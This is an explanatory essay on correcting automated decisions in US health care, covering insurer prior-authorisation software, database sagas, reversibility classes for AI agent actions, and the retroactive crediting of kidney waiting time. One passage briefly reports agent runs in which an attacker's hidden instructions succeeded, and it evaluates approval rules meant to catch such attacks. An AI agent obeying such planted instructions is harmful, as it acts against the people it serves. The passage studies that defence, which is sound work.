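# Reversing automated decisions in health care after others have acted on them

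## Who makes automated decisions in health care and who acts on them

An automated decision is any software output that determines or influences what happens to a request, a payment, a record or a person. Reversing one in health care means changing it and then dealing with what other people have already done because of it. Insurers use such software to approve care and pay bills. Hospitals use it to write up visits and prepare bills, and patients have started using it to contest refusals. Most of these outputs soon leave the organisation that produced them, and people elsewhere act on them.

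A payer is the insurer or public programme that decides on coverage and pays for care. A provider is the hospital, clinic, nursing facility, pharmacy or clinician that gives the care and bills for it. Medicare, the American federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, is a payer. In traditional Medicare, the government pays providers directly for each service. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, the government pays an insurer a fixed sum for each person it enrols, and the insurer must cover everything traditional Medicare covers except hospice care. More than half of Medicare beneficiaries are now in these plans. Medicaid, which the states and the federal government fund together, covers people on low incomes, often also through private plans.

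A claim is the bill that a provider sends to a payer. Prior authorisation is the payer's decision, before care is given, on whether it will cover that care. Payers use it to promote appropriate and cost-effective care and to reduce wasteful spending, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. An appeal is a formal request to reconsider a refusal. In Medicare Advantage, the first appeal goes to the plan that refused. If the plan upholds its refusal, the case passes automatically to an independent reviewer under contract to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. There are three further levels of appeal, the last of which is a federal court.

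### The path of one request

Suppose an 82-year-old woman in a Medicare Advantage plan is in hospital with a broken hip. She cannot yet manage stairs, and her doctors want her to spend some weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The hospital almost certainly has to ask the plan for approval first. In 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage enrollees are in plans that require prior authorisation for such a stay, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF.

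The hospital's discharge staff send the authorisation request, and software may already have written part of it. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that generative AI now adds summaries of patient visits to the medical record and produces text for authorisation requests. The request often goes to a contractor instead of the plan. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a review by the federal health department's inspector general, covered 19 insurers. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned* (2026) puts their share of Medicare Advantage enrolment at about 86%. One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of all the requests for nursing facility admission that these insurers received in June 2024. It belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the insurer UnitedHealthcare,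 and also works for rival insurers.

Software then sorts the request. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes this step in detail, using more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, most of them dated 2019 to 2022. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that split requests into "auto approved" and "force pended", which meant held for a team of clinical and non-clinical reviewers. The model weighed how often the insurer denied the service, how prone the service was to fraud or waste, and how much money the insurer would save by approving the request automatically instead of paying someone to read the file.

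An automatic approval goes next to the hospital. A pended request goes to a reviewer at the plan or its contractor, who reads the file and either approves the request or passes it up to a doctor. The request for the woman with the broken hip will probably go to a reviewer. In late 2022 CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, calculated that software approved 76% of its Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other procedures, but only 11% of decisions on admission to facilities and length of stay.

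Next the plan issues its ruling. A decision is released when it is sent or becomes visible to anyone outside the organisation that made it. Before release, the plan can correct a mistake on its own. After release, others may rely on the ruling, meaning that they act, or decide not to act, because of it. If the plan approves, the hospital's staff find a place, the nursing facility accepts the patient, and the hospital discharges her and gives her bed to someone else. If the plan refuses, the hospital can keep her while it appeals, or send her home with visiting nurses. Her family can also pay for the facility themselves, though few could easily afford it. The average payment in traditional Medicare was $16,000 per stay in 2023.

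Days a patient spends in hospital awaiting approval can reduce what the hospital effectively earns from Medicare Advantage patients, according to an industry analysis cited by the Senate Subcommittee's staff. The patient may pay as well, since many plans charge enrollees a daily amount for a hospital stay, according to KFF.

Suppose the plan approves and she moves. The facility's nurses and therapists treat her based on that approval. The plan can review the stay while it is under way, which is called concurrent review, and can send a notice that coverage is about to end. She and her family then have to decide whether to leave, pay or appeal. Meanwhile, the facility submits its claim. The plan's claims system, which is at least partly automated at almost any large insurer, determines whether to pay and how much. The facility spends the money on wages and supplies.

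Regulators are the last to act on these decisions. Each year plans tell CMS how many authorisation rulings they made, how many requests they denied and how the appeals ended, without a breakdown by type of service. The inspector general's more detailed review of June 2024 rulings appeared in June 2026. Medicare limits coverage of a nursing facility stay to 100 days, so the stays at issue were long over by then. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, responded to the review on 14 July by asking UnitedHealthcare for records on its handling of requests for such stays, with two weeks to answer. Their letter may change how the insurer treats later patients.

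### Rules, scores and agents

The software involved is of three kinds. The oldest is the fixed rule, which approves a request if it meets a list of written conditions. Insurers have used such decision trees for years. CVS told the Senate Subcommittee that its "rules engine" approved requests that met a defined set of criteria. A person can read a fixed rule and work out why it gave a particular answer, but a faulty rule gives the same wrong answer in every matching case until someone rewrites it.

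A predictive score comes from a model fitted to past cases. CVS also had one of these models, which approved requests that were likely to be approved, judging by earlier requests. Somebody has to choose the score above which the insurer approves a request without a human reading it, and CVS staff tested two such thresholds in 2019. The stricter one approved a request only where the saving in staff time would always exceed the expected cost of approving care that staff would have refused. The looser one allowed approvals up to the point where the saving equaled the expected cost. On nearly half a million past Medicare Advantage requests, the stricter threshold produced a net saving of about $3.6 million and the looser one a net loss of more than $400,000. Their "mistake" rates were 1.5% and 2.1%, respectively.

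CVS defined a mistake as an automatic approval of a request that its own staff thought they should have denied. So the test measured errors that cost the insurer money, and it did not count cases where staff would have wrongly refused a patient. CVS said it did not use these models for admission decisions in the years the Senate staff examined. It began using a version in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities only.

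Scores can also predict quantities. In 2019 naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, projected that one nursing facility patient would need 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17.

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that receives a goal and carries out several steps towards it by itself. For an authorisation request, it might find the relevant records, fill in the payer's form, submit it, read the reply and draft an appeal. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* describes newer tools that draft submissions and handle multi-stage appeals. An agent can send several outputs to different recipients before anyone looks at the first, so its errors take more work to trace than those of a rule or a score, which usually produces one output at one point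 in the process.

Full automation is possible without an agent. Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for providers, is working with a national insurer on what it calls "touchless" authorisation, in which no employee on either side handles the request. The answer comes back within an hour, and the company claims a 92% success rate but does not explain what counts as success. So far it covers only radiology, where requests are numerous and the necessary fields are known in advance.

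### Deciding and routing

Any of these tools can either decide a case or route it. A tool decides a case if its output takes effect without anyone's approval. It routes a case if its output only determines whether a person sees the case, which person, and with what information. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization*, a presentation to MACPAC (Rogers and Jones, 2026), defines automation as tools that "supplement or replace human action or decision making", which covers both.

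Insurers maintain that, where refusals are concerned, their software only routes. In July 2026 Wayne DeVeydt, UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, told reporters that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied, and Cigna and Aetna have likewise said that they never use AI to deny care. As a statement about approvals this is hard to accept, because a request that software approves without a human reader is a request that software has decided. The more defensible version is the one that insurers gave the Senate Subcommittee: the software may approve on its own, but any final denial for lack of medical necessity must come from a physician. (Medicare Advantage rules and several state laws also require a clinician's review of such denials.)

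Even this version doesn't cover refusals on administrative grounds, such as when the policy excludes the service, and employees without clinical training may make those decisions. Automated refusals also don't require AI. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of using an automated process to deny claims in bulk, without reviewing each one for medical necessity. The settlement set up a fund to compensate the people affected.

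The main reply to the insurers is about how requests are routed. Stacie Sutter, a vice president at Ensemble, accepts that AI does not deny requests itself, but she told TechTarget that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Her employer works for providers, who gain when insurers deny less, and she offered no figures. But she is plainly right about the structure of the process. If software can only approve requests, as the insurers say, then every clinical denial comes from the requests it did not approve.

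Routing does not necessarily lead to more denials, since a doctor reading every file might have refused the same ones. A little evidence comes from UnitedHealthcare's test of its sorting model in early 2021, when reviews became faster and the denial rate rose, although clinicians still made the denials. The company said reviewers were now finding evidence against approval that the original review had missed. That may be right, but the rate could also have risen because reviewers treated pended cases as suspect. The committee minutes that the Senate staff quote do not show which explanation is correct.

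It is also not always clear what a tool is being used to do. Notes in a January 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation describe a naviHealth coordinator running nH Predict, while the patient is still in hospital, "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealthcare later told the Subcommittee that if the notes implied that the algorithm ruled on admissions, they were wrong. The difference matters to the hospital, which can appeal a denial but cannot contest a routing decision it doesn't know about. Hospitals do not ordinarily learn that software set a request aside, or why, and insurers frequently treat their criteria as proprietary.

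### Volume and speed

Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorisation rulings in 2024, or 1.7 per enrollee, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for only a short list of services, made about 628,000. More than nine in ten of the Medicare Advantage rulings were approvals in full, so hospitals and patients who act on these rulings are mostly acting on approvals. The gap between the two programmes may narrow a little, because in January 2026 CMS began a trial in six states that uses AI and similar tools to run prior authorisation for selected services in traditional Medicare.

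The rulings also come quickly. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the median response time in Medicare Advantage in 2025 at about one day for standard requests and just under ten hours for urgent ones. The legal limits that year were 14 days and 72 hours. These medians come from the largest insurers, which together have 69% of enrolment, and they pool every kind of medical service. The same figure can include a scan that software approves in seconds and a nursing facility request that a reviewer takes a week to decide, so the woman with the broken hip cannot infer much about her own wait from it.

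Digital Insurance reports that UnitedHealth wants AI to process 80% of its prior authorisations in real time by the end of 2027, which would leave little room for a person to read each request first. Every claim and authorisation at the company already runs through AI, according to PYMNTS's *UnitedHealth Says AI Now Runs Every Function of Its Business* (2026), though that could mean anything from scanning a fax to approving a hospital stay. State regulators surveyed 93 insurers and found that 84% use AI or machine learning for some task. Many insurers do not document how accurate their models are, as Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making* points out, which makes it hard to estimate how many of these decisions are wrong.

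A hospital can therefore get an answer within a day and discharge the patient soon after, while the inspector general's findings on the same kind of ruling took two years to appear. An error may be discovered at any point in between, after the patient has moved or gone home, the facility has spent the payment, and the plan has sent its figures to CMS. What can still be corrected once each of them has acted?

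## Overturning, restoring and compensating

Suppose the plan had refused to cover the nursing facility stay for the woman with the broken hip. She goes home, and two months later she wins her appeal. The plan has reversed its decision, but a late approval cannot supply the therapy she needed in the first weeks. By then she may have learned to manage her stairs, or she may have fallen on them. It helps to separate three things people mean by "reversed": overturning the decision, restoring the patient's position and compensating the patient.

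Overturning a decision means changing its official status, as when an appeal turns a denial into an approval. Restoring means returning the affected people and records to the state they would have been in without the error. Compensating means offsetting an effect later without erasing it, for example with a refund or a corrected notice. Residual loss is the harm that remains after every available correction.

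Restoration means putting a person in the position they would have been in without the error, which often differs from their position before it. The woman was in a hospital bed before the refusal, and returning her there two months later would restore nothing. Restoring her would mean making her as mobile as a stay in the facility would have made her, but nobody can arrange that or say with much confidence how mobile she would have been.

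Her appeal overturned the decision without restoring what she had lost or compensating her for it. A high rate of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that patients got back what they had lost. Restoration can also happen alone. If software puts the wrong drug into a draft note and the doctor removes the drug before anyone else reads the note, the record is as it would have been without the error, and there is no official decision to overturn or harm to offset. A health plan that stands by its denial but pays the family to end the dispute has compensated them without overturning or restoring anything.

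Refunds are harder to classify as restoring or compensating. Suppose the family paid for the stay themselves, so the patient got the care, and the plan later overturned its refusal and repaid them. The refund almost fully restores the family if the money came from savings they did not need in the meantime, but only compensates them if they sold a car to raise it.

### Sagas

Software engineers have a precise account of compensation, which comes from database research. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. While it is open, other transactions may have to wait for the data it uses, so a long transaction can delay shorter ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga, so that other work can go on in between. The database guarantees that either the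 whole saga finishes or compensating transactions run to amend the completed part. Each step therefore needs a compensating step.

The drawback is that other people can see and use the result of a step before the sequence is complete. Health care has never had an alternative, because no hospital can make a nursing facility, an ambulance company and a family wait until it has settled every detail of a discharge.

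Take a transfer arranged by an AI agent that has misread the woman's record. She has a fever and is not fit to leave. Before anyone notices, the agent has taken three steps:

- T1: it reserves a bed at the nursing facility.
- T2: it books an ambulance to take her there.
- T3: it tells her daughter to be at the facility at two o'clock.

Each step has a compensation. C1 releases the bed, C2 cancels the ambulance and C3 tells the daughter that the transfer is off. The compensations run in reverse order, so the full sequence is T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1.

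The agent undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps depend on earlier ones. An ambulance booking is useful only while the receiving facility has a bed for the patient. If the agent released the bed first, the ambulance would be due to take her to a facility with no room until the agent cancelled the booking, and if the recovery failed before then, the booking would remain in place. In reverse order, a failure after C3 leaves both the ambulance and the bed booked, and a failure after C2 leaves only a bed that nobody needs. Either failure wastes resources but does not strand a patient.

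Such breakdowns are a practical worry. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues observe that many developers can write and test a saga but few get it right when the server crashes. Their remedy is software that resumes the work after a crash and makes sure that the compensations run. (Two of them work for DBOS, a company that makes such software.)

Steps would have to be undone in reverse order even if each had a perfect inverse. If T1 runs first, then T2, then T3, the sequence is written T3∘T2∘T1. Its inverse is T1⁻¹∘T2⁻¹∘T3⁻¹, which undoes T3 first. The order matters unless the steps do not affect one another.

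Even if all three compensations succeed, some losses remain, so they are not true inverses, which would leave the world as if the steps had never happened. Cancelling the ambulance may cost a fee. The facility may have turned away another patient while it was holding the bed, and that patient is now somewhere else. The daughter has left work early and lost an afternoon's pay.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) sets out the theory for this situation. It deals with transactions that looked correct when the system completed them but that someone later found to be mistaken. A payer's wrong approvals usually follow the same pattern. Once other transactions have read the results of the mistaken one, one remedy is to undo those too, then any that read their results, and so on with no obvious limit. For the transfer, this would mean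 moving the other patient out of the bed she has since found. Korth and his colleagues instead leave the dependent transactions alone and undo the mistaken one "in a semantic manner, rather than by physically restoring a prior state".

Their everyday example is a customer who returns goods. The shop can give a full refund or store credit. The sale may also have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, so someone has to decide whether to cancel the order and delete the name. No general rule settles these choices, so they depend on the shop's policy.

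Korth and colleagues judge the outcome of compensation by comparing it with a hypothetical history in which the dependent transactions ran and the mistaken one did not. This standard is close to the definition of restoration above, and they acknowledge that compensation need not meet it. Compensation guarantees only a consistent state, in which the records agree with each other. A payer's files can therefore be consistent even though the patient is worse off than she would have been without the mistake.

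### Five classes of action

Before a hospital lets an agent act, it would like to know which of these corrections will be available afterwards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes labelling each action with a Reversibility Class for this purpose. The class depends on the action, its details and the powers of whoever is acting (the "principal").

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for an agent |
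|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded and knowable cost, to an equivalent state that the principal accepts | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
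| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible; includes disclosure and unrecoverable destruction | Never act alone |

An action with several effects takes the class of the worst one, and an action that the system does not recognise counts as R4.

R1 is the only class that guarantees that a change can be undone exactly. It requires that the prior state is recorded in full, that the principal already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. A hospital that finds a mistake in a claim it has sent may have a complete copy of the correct version, but it fails the second condition because it cannot write that version into the payer's system. A payer that wants to reverse a denial can rewrite its own file, but it fails the third condition if the hospital has already read the denial letter.

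Waghmare and Sufi tested several recovery methods on small files and databases they had created for the tests. In the file trials, an agent edited a text, and in some cases a second writer then made a legitimate change. The researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's edit, on four versions of the text. Restoring a saved snapshot of the whole file worked in all four trials where nobody had changed the file after the agent's edit. When a second writer had changed it, restoring the snapshot erased that writer's work in all eight trials.

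A more cautious method, which restores the file only if nobody has changed it since, preserved the later work in all eight trials but also left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed the mistake and kept the later work in the four trials where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it stopped without changing the file.

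Undo also failed in trials with Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of their files. In one trial, an agent saved a version and a colleague saved another on top of it. The undo command then removed the colleague's version from the official history instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file survived on disk. In another trial, the agent saved its version in the middle of a merge, and the undo command restored the files but lost the markers that showed a merge was in progress.

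The agent created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the colleague's row. Narrower corrections did better. When the agent had changed a single value, restoring only that value preserved a colleague's change to another row. If the colleague had changed the same row, the correction did nothing.

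The result of eight out of eight doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, because replacing a whole file with an earlier copy always removes whatever has been added since. But the trials do show a gap in the three conditions. The earlier state was on record, the agent could write it back and no outsider had seen anything, yet the restoration still did damage because the earlier state lacked later additions that would have been there even without the error. If a hospital removed a software error from a medication list by restoring yesterday's copy, it would also delete the penicillin allergy that a nurse entered this morning.

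In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) build the same caution into an interface for supervising agents. If a colleague has edited a shared document since the checkpoint, the software asks the user to resolve the conflict instead of overwriting the edit.

The same action can need different labels in different settings. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that held unsaved text. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor came back in none of the three.

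The labels are much less well supported than the recovery trials. The registry covers 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. All the labels are drafts that the authors wrote with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. For 139 of those, an AI system proposed the rating and Sufi approved it in batches. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were higher. The disagreement was greatest over R1, the class for tools that the registry calls restorable. Sufi's review kept only one of these 31 tools in R1 and moved the other 30 to a higher class, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could undo it. A hospital should therefore ask for a demonstration when a tool is labeled as allowing exact restoration.

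The paper also replays 2,158 recorded agent runs, from simulated work in fields such as banking, travel and retail, and counts where its rules would have paused for approval. In 29 runs, an attacker's hidden instructions had succeeded and the action responsible could be identified. The rules would have paused before that action in all 29, while a simple policy of asking before every write would have done so in 18. The rules would have paused only nine more times than the simple policy across 1,209 ordinary runs, but their entire advantage came from treating the reading of web pages as a possible leak. Because the work was simulated, no real person had received or acted on anything the agents did.

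*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes to address a different problem, in which a user changes her mind while an agent is halfway through a task. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. (The name is unfortunate, since an idempotent action is strictly one that has no further effect when repeated, and setting a switch to "on" is idempotent even when it changes something.) Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further step makes the result acceptable. Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only a prohibitively burdensome one. Zhai and colleagues credit this scheme to research on sagas.

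The classes correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4, with nothing quite like R3. The two schemes differ most seriously on messages. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. I think the stricter rule suits health care better, because in both schemes whoever gave the agent its task decides whether a compensation is "acceptable". A hospital may be satisfied with a corrected letter, but the patient who spent a week believing the first one has no say in that decision.

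Zhai and colleagues mainly claim that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Their proof follows directly from the definitions, so it would be hard to dispute, but we learn little from it. Their practical advice is sound. Even a cleverer agent cannot unsend a message, so they recommend giving it tools with an undo or leaving the irreversible steps until last. They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. This ratio can mislead because it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with nine such tools and one that submits claims scores 0.9, even if it submits claims all day.

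The algorithm goes back to the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and compensates from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, its results were about as good as those from starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. As printed, however, the algorithm compensates for actions in the order they were taken, whereas a saga does so in reverse, so in the hospital transfer it would release the bed before cancelling the ambulance.

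### Six actions in health care

Waghmare and Sufi do not classify medical actions, but their rules are definite enough to try on some.

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a record to prepare a request | R0 | It changes nothing |
| Saving a draft note | R1 | The earlier version is on file and the writer can put it back |
| Booking an ambulance | R2 | The hospital can cancel for a known fee |
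| Stopping an infusion | R3 or R4 | It changes the patient's physical state |
| Submitting a claim | R4 | It sends the patient's diagnoses and treatment to the payer |
| Sending a diagnosis to a patient | R4 | The patient cannot unlearn it |

The draft note can have effects that restoring its text does not reverse. If a nurse on the ward reads the draft and gives the drug it mentions, the hospital can still restore the text exactly, but the patient has already had the drug. The nurse's knowledge of the draft does not count against R1, because only an outside party's knowledge does. For clinical records, "outside party" should include anyone who could act on the draft, so a draft should qualify for R1 only while its writer alone can see it.

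Stopping an infusion is R3 on a literal reading, since that class covers physical changes and a nurse has to restart the pump. A ten-minute gap hardly matters for maintenance fluids, but it can kill a patient in shock who is on noradrenaline, which holds up blood pressure and wears off within minutes. Waghmare and Sufi label a tool by its broadest effect and then allow exceptions for specific, narrower uses. On that principle, a general command to stop any infusion is R4, and a hospital could lower it to R3 for named fluids.

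The R4 classification is hardest to defend for a submitted claim. Payers routinely correct or withdraw claims, so the financial effect looks like R2. But the payer has also received a list of diagnoses and may already have used it, and the worst effect determines the class. I would keep R4 but question its rule, "never act alone", which would require a person to approve every claim, including routine and correct ones. Waghmare and Sufi warn that reversibility is no substitute for judging severity, and they allow explicit authorisation of an R4 action. A hospital could reasonably give that authorisation for simple claims but not for diagnoses, though both are classed as R4.

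A sent diagnosis stays in R4 even if the patient has not opened the message, because the class describes what happens when an action succeeds as intended. Whether the hospital could still withdraw the message at that point is a separate question of timing. A denial notice is R4 for the same reason, even though the payer can overturn it the next morning. Overturning the denial changes its official status but does not by itself undo its real consequences, as with the woman with the broken hip.

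### The kidney waiting list

The American transplant system has tried to correct a faulty formula for thousands of people at once. Laboratories used the formula to estimate glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, from a blood test. From 1999 the standard formula raised every Black patient's result by 21%, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026). The formula's developers justified this by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average. An adult on the transplant list starts to build up waiting time at an eGFR of 20 or below, or on starting regular dialysis. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got 21.8, so her waiting time did not start until her kidneys got worse.

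The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, prohibited race-based formulas in July 2022. The ban prevented new errors but did not correct those already on the waiting list, so from January 2023 OPTN required hospitals to look for Black candidates whom the formulas had delayed and to backdate their waiting time. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* applies the standard of restoration by crediting these candidates with the waiting time they "would have had" with a race-neutral calculation.

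HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates had received a credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The mean was about 2.4 years, higher than the median because a few people had lost far more time than the rest. In the records Obayemi and colleagues examined at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest single credit was 21 years.

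These figures come from a national study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* led by Rohan Khazanchi, a doctor in Boston. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that 7,484 of the candidates with a credit received a kidney during the study. Some would have received one anyway, so the transplant rate for Black candidates is the better measure of the policy. It rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. The study compares the periods before and after the change, without a randomised control group, but one would expect a jump at that moment if the credits worked.

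If a candidate is still waiting and her old results are on file, her record can be corrected about as fully as any record can be. The hospital overturns her official starting date and replaces it with the one she should have had. An OPTN proposal, *Modify waiting time for candidates*, promised that waiting time "will be restored", which is accurate for the date but not for her health. If she spent two years of that time on dialysis when she could have had a transplant, the credit compensates her by shortening the rest of her wait, but the two years are a residual loss.

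The credit applies only to registered candidates, so it cannot help people who had died or otherwise left the list. Of the 274 Black patients eligible for review at Northwestern, nine had died by the time the hospital assessed them, 26 had left the list for other reasons and 26 had already had their transplant, perhaps later than they should have. There are no comparable figures for the two decades in which the formula was in general use. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counted 1,393 deaths among Black candidates on the list in the single year to July 2022, though the formula had not delayed all of them. A payment to the families of those who died would be compensation of a kind, though not to the patients themselves.

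The policy also did not reach everyone who was alive and waiting. At Northwestern, 109 of the 274 received a credit, while 104 did not because the hospital could not find a qualifying laboratory result. Nationally, fewer than one in three Black candidates received one. Some of the others may have had no claim, because their doctors discovered the disease only after their kidneys had failed. Khazanchi also suspects that some hospitals had more staff to search old records, often from other health systems. Exact restoration requires a record of the patient's earlier state, which for many was at a clinic they had left years before.

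A credit for one candidate moves others down the waiting list. Khazanchi's team found no significant change in the transplant rate for candidates of other races, and Ebony Boulware, a professor of medicine who was not involved in the study, concluded that the policy "did not harm individuals of other races". That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the number of kidney transplants was growing at the time, from 24,435 in the year to July 2022 to 26,835 in the year after, by Howell's count. With more kidneys available, a group's rate can stay the same even if some of its members wait longer than they otherwise would have, and the group's average does not identify them.

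I think that in principle those people lost nothing they were entitled to. Without the faulty formula they would have been lower on the list all along, so the credits took away an advantage that the error had given them. That reasoning is less satisfying for someone who had planned around her old position, for example by not asking her brother for a kidney because her turn seemed close. The policy also left past transplants alone, as it had to. A kidney that went to the wrong person in 2019 is in that person's body, and that transplant is a clear example of a dependent transaction that nobody should undo.

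Black candidates whom the formula delayed, but whose old results nobody can find, received no credit and have dropped behind those who did. Hospitals must still submit credits for eligible candidates, so finding an old blood test could still move one of these patients up the list. But Obayemi and colleagues cite reports that some clinics and health systems have been erasing results calculated with the race-based formula.

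## When an outcome passes beyond recall

Suppose the woman with the broken hip has reached the nursing facility, and her plan wrongly concludes that she can manage at home and sends a notice that coverage will end on Friday. The error has four stages: the plan makes the decision, it sends the notice, the woman or her daughter reads it, and one of them relies on it. The stage at which the error becomes irreversible depends on what one wants to reverse.

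Once the notice has gone out, the plan needs someone else's help to correct the date, even if that is only a daughter answering her phone. But the woman has lost nothing yet, and whether anyone can restore her position depends on what happens next.

If the notice is still unread in her online account, the plan can replace it, and she will be where she would have been without the error. A paper letter is harder to stop, though a phone call may reach her first. But the plan may not know whether she has already learned what the notice says. A website can record that someone opened a message, but no record shows whether a nurse read a letter aloud. Under Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes, any message to an outsider counts as irreversible, even if it is unopened. That is a sound basis for deciding whether to send a message, since the sender cannot count on correcting it before it is read,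 but it is still worth trying to correct a wrong notice that has gone out.

If the daughter reads the notice on Wednesday evening and the plan calls on Thursday morning to withdraw it, the therapy continues, her mother keeps her bed, and the remaining harm is one bad night. Some information, however, does harm as soon as someone reads it. If a clinic mistakenly sends a man's HIV result to his employer, the harm begins when the employer opens it. It can also be hard to establish that nobody has relied on a notice, because a patient who quietly decides not to appeal leaves no record.

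If the daughter pays the facility for the weekend out of her savings, the plan can refund her. If she instead takes her mother home on Friday, and her mother falls and breaks the other hip, the plan can reinstate the coverage and pay for the operation, but it cannot undo the injury.

After a decision is sent, the sender can no longer correct a mistake alone. Once the recipient has acted on it, full restoration is possible only where money or further work can make good the loss. When the recipient is a computer, it may act almost immediately. For example, a pharmacy system that accepts cancellation messages automatically can act on one within seconds, without anybody reading it.

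### Real actions and output commit

Database researchers had to define these limits exactly, because a computer that crashes halfway through a job needs a rule for what it may undo. Jim Gray developed much of the theory at IBM in the 1970s. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, can and must be undone if the transaction fails. Real actions, such as paying out money from a cash dispenser, cannot be undone.

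Gray illustrated the difference with Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out after killing the Minotaur. Theseus could retrace his steps, but he could not undo the killing. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, Gray gave drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile as modern examples of actions that can't be undone.

He also counted commitment as a real action. A system commits a transaction when it makes the changes permanent, and after that only another transaction can alter their effects. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone pays the difference. Accountants have long worked the same way, adding a correcting entry to the books instead of altering the wrong one.

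Gray's rule for real actions is to delay them until the transaction commits. Until then, the system only lists them as instructions. It discards the list if the transaction fails and carries out the instructions if it commits. The instructions are numbered so that a system that crashes partway through can restart the list and skip whatever it has already done. A payer following this rule would finish checking the patient's identity, policy and file before its system sent anything, so a mismatch at even the last check would stop the notice.

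The system should also hide a transaction's ordinary changes until that transaction commits. Otherwise a second transaction could read them and commit, and if the first then failed, the second would already be permanent.

Engineers who build systems of connected computers call a version of this the output commit problem. For example, a payer's system might save a copy of its state at 10:00, send a hospital an approval at 10:05 and crash at 10:06. When it restarts from the 10:00 copy, it has no record of the approval and may refuse the same request. The hospital still has the approval, because restoring the payer's system doesn't undo what has happened at the hospital. The solution is for the system to send nothing outside until it has safely stored whatever it needs to reproduce the message and the steps that led to it.

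That usually takes a fraction of a second, and afterwards a crash the engineers planned for cannot force the payer to withdraw the approval. But the approval may still be wrong, and an error of judgement can surface a day or ten years later. A payer can therefore never be sure that it will not want to withdraw a ruling, and can only choose how long to wait before sending it.

Davies, also at IBM, worked with his colleague Bjork on a broader idea, the sphere of control. This is a boundary around the effects of a group of operations, within which one party can still revoke those effects without anyone else's agreement. Davies drew on how human organisations divide their work, and the idea is easy to apply to them. A reviewer's draft lies within the reviewer's sphere, which lies within the plan's. Once a hospital has discharged a patient because of the plan's ruling, the effects lie outside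 the plan's sphere, since the plan does not control the hospital's beds.

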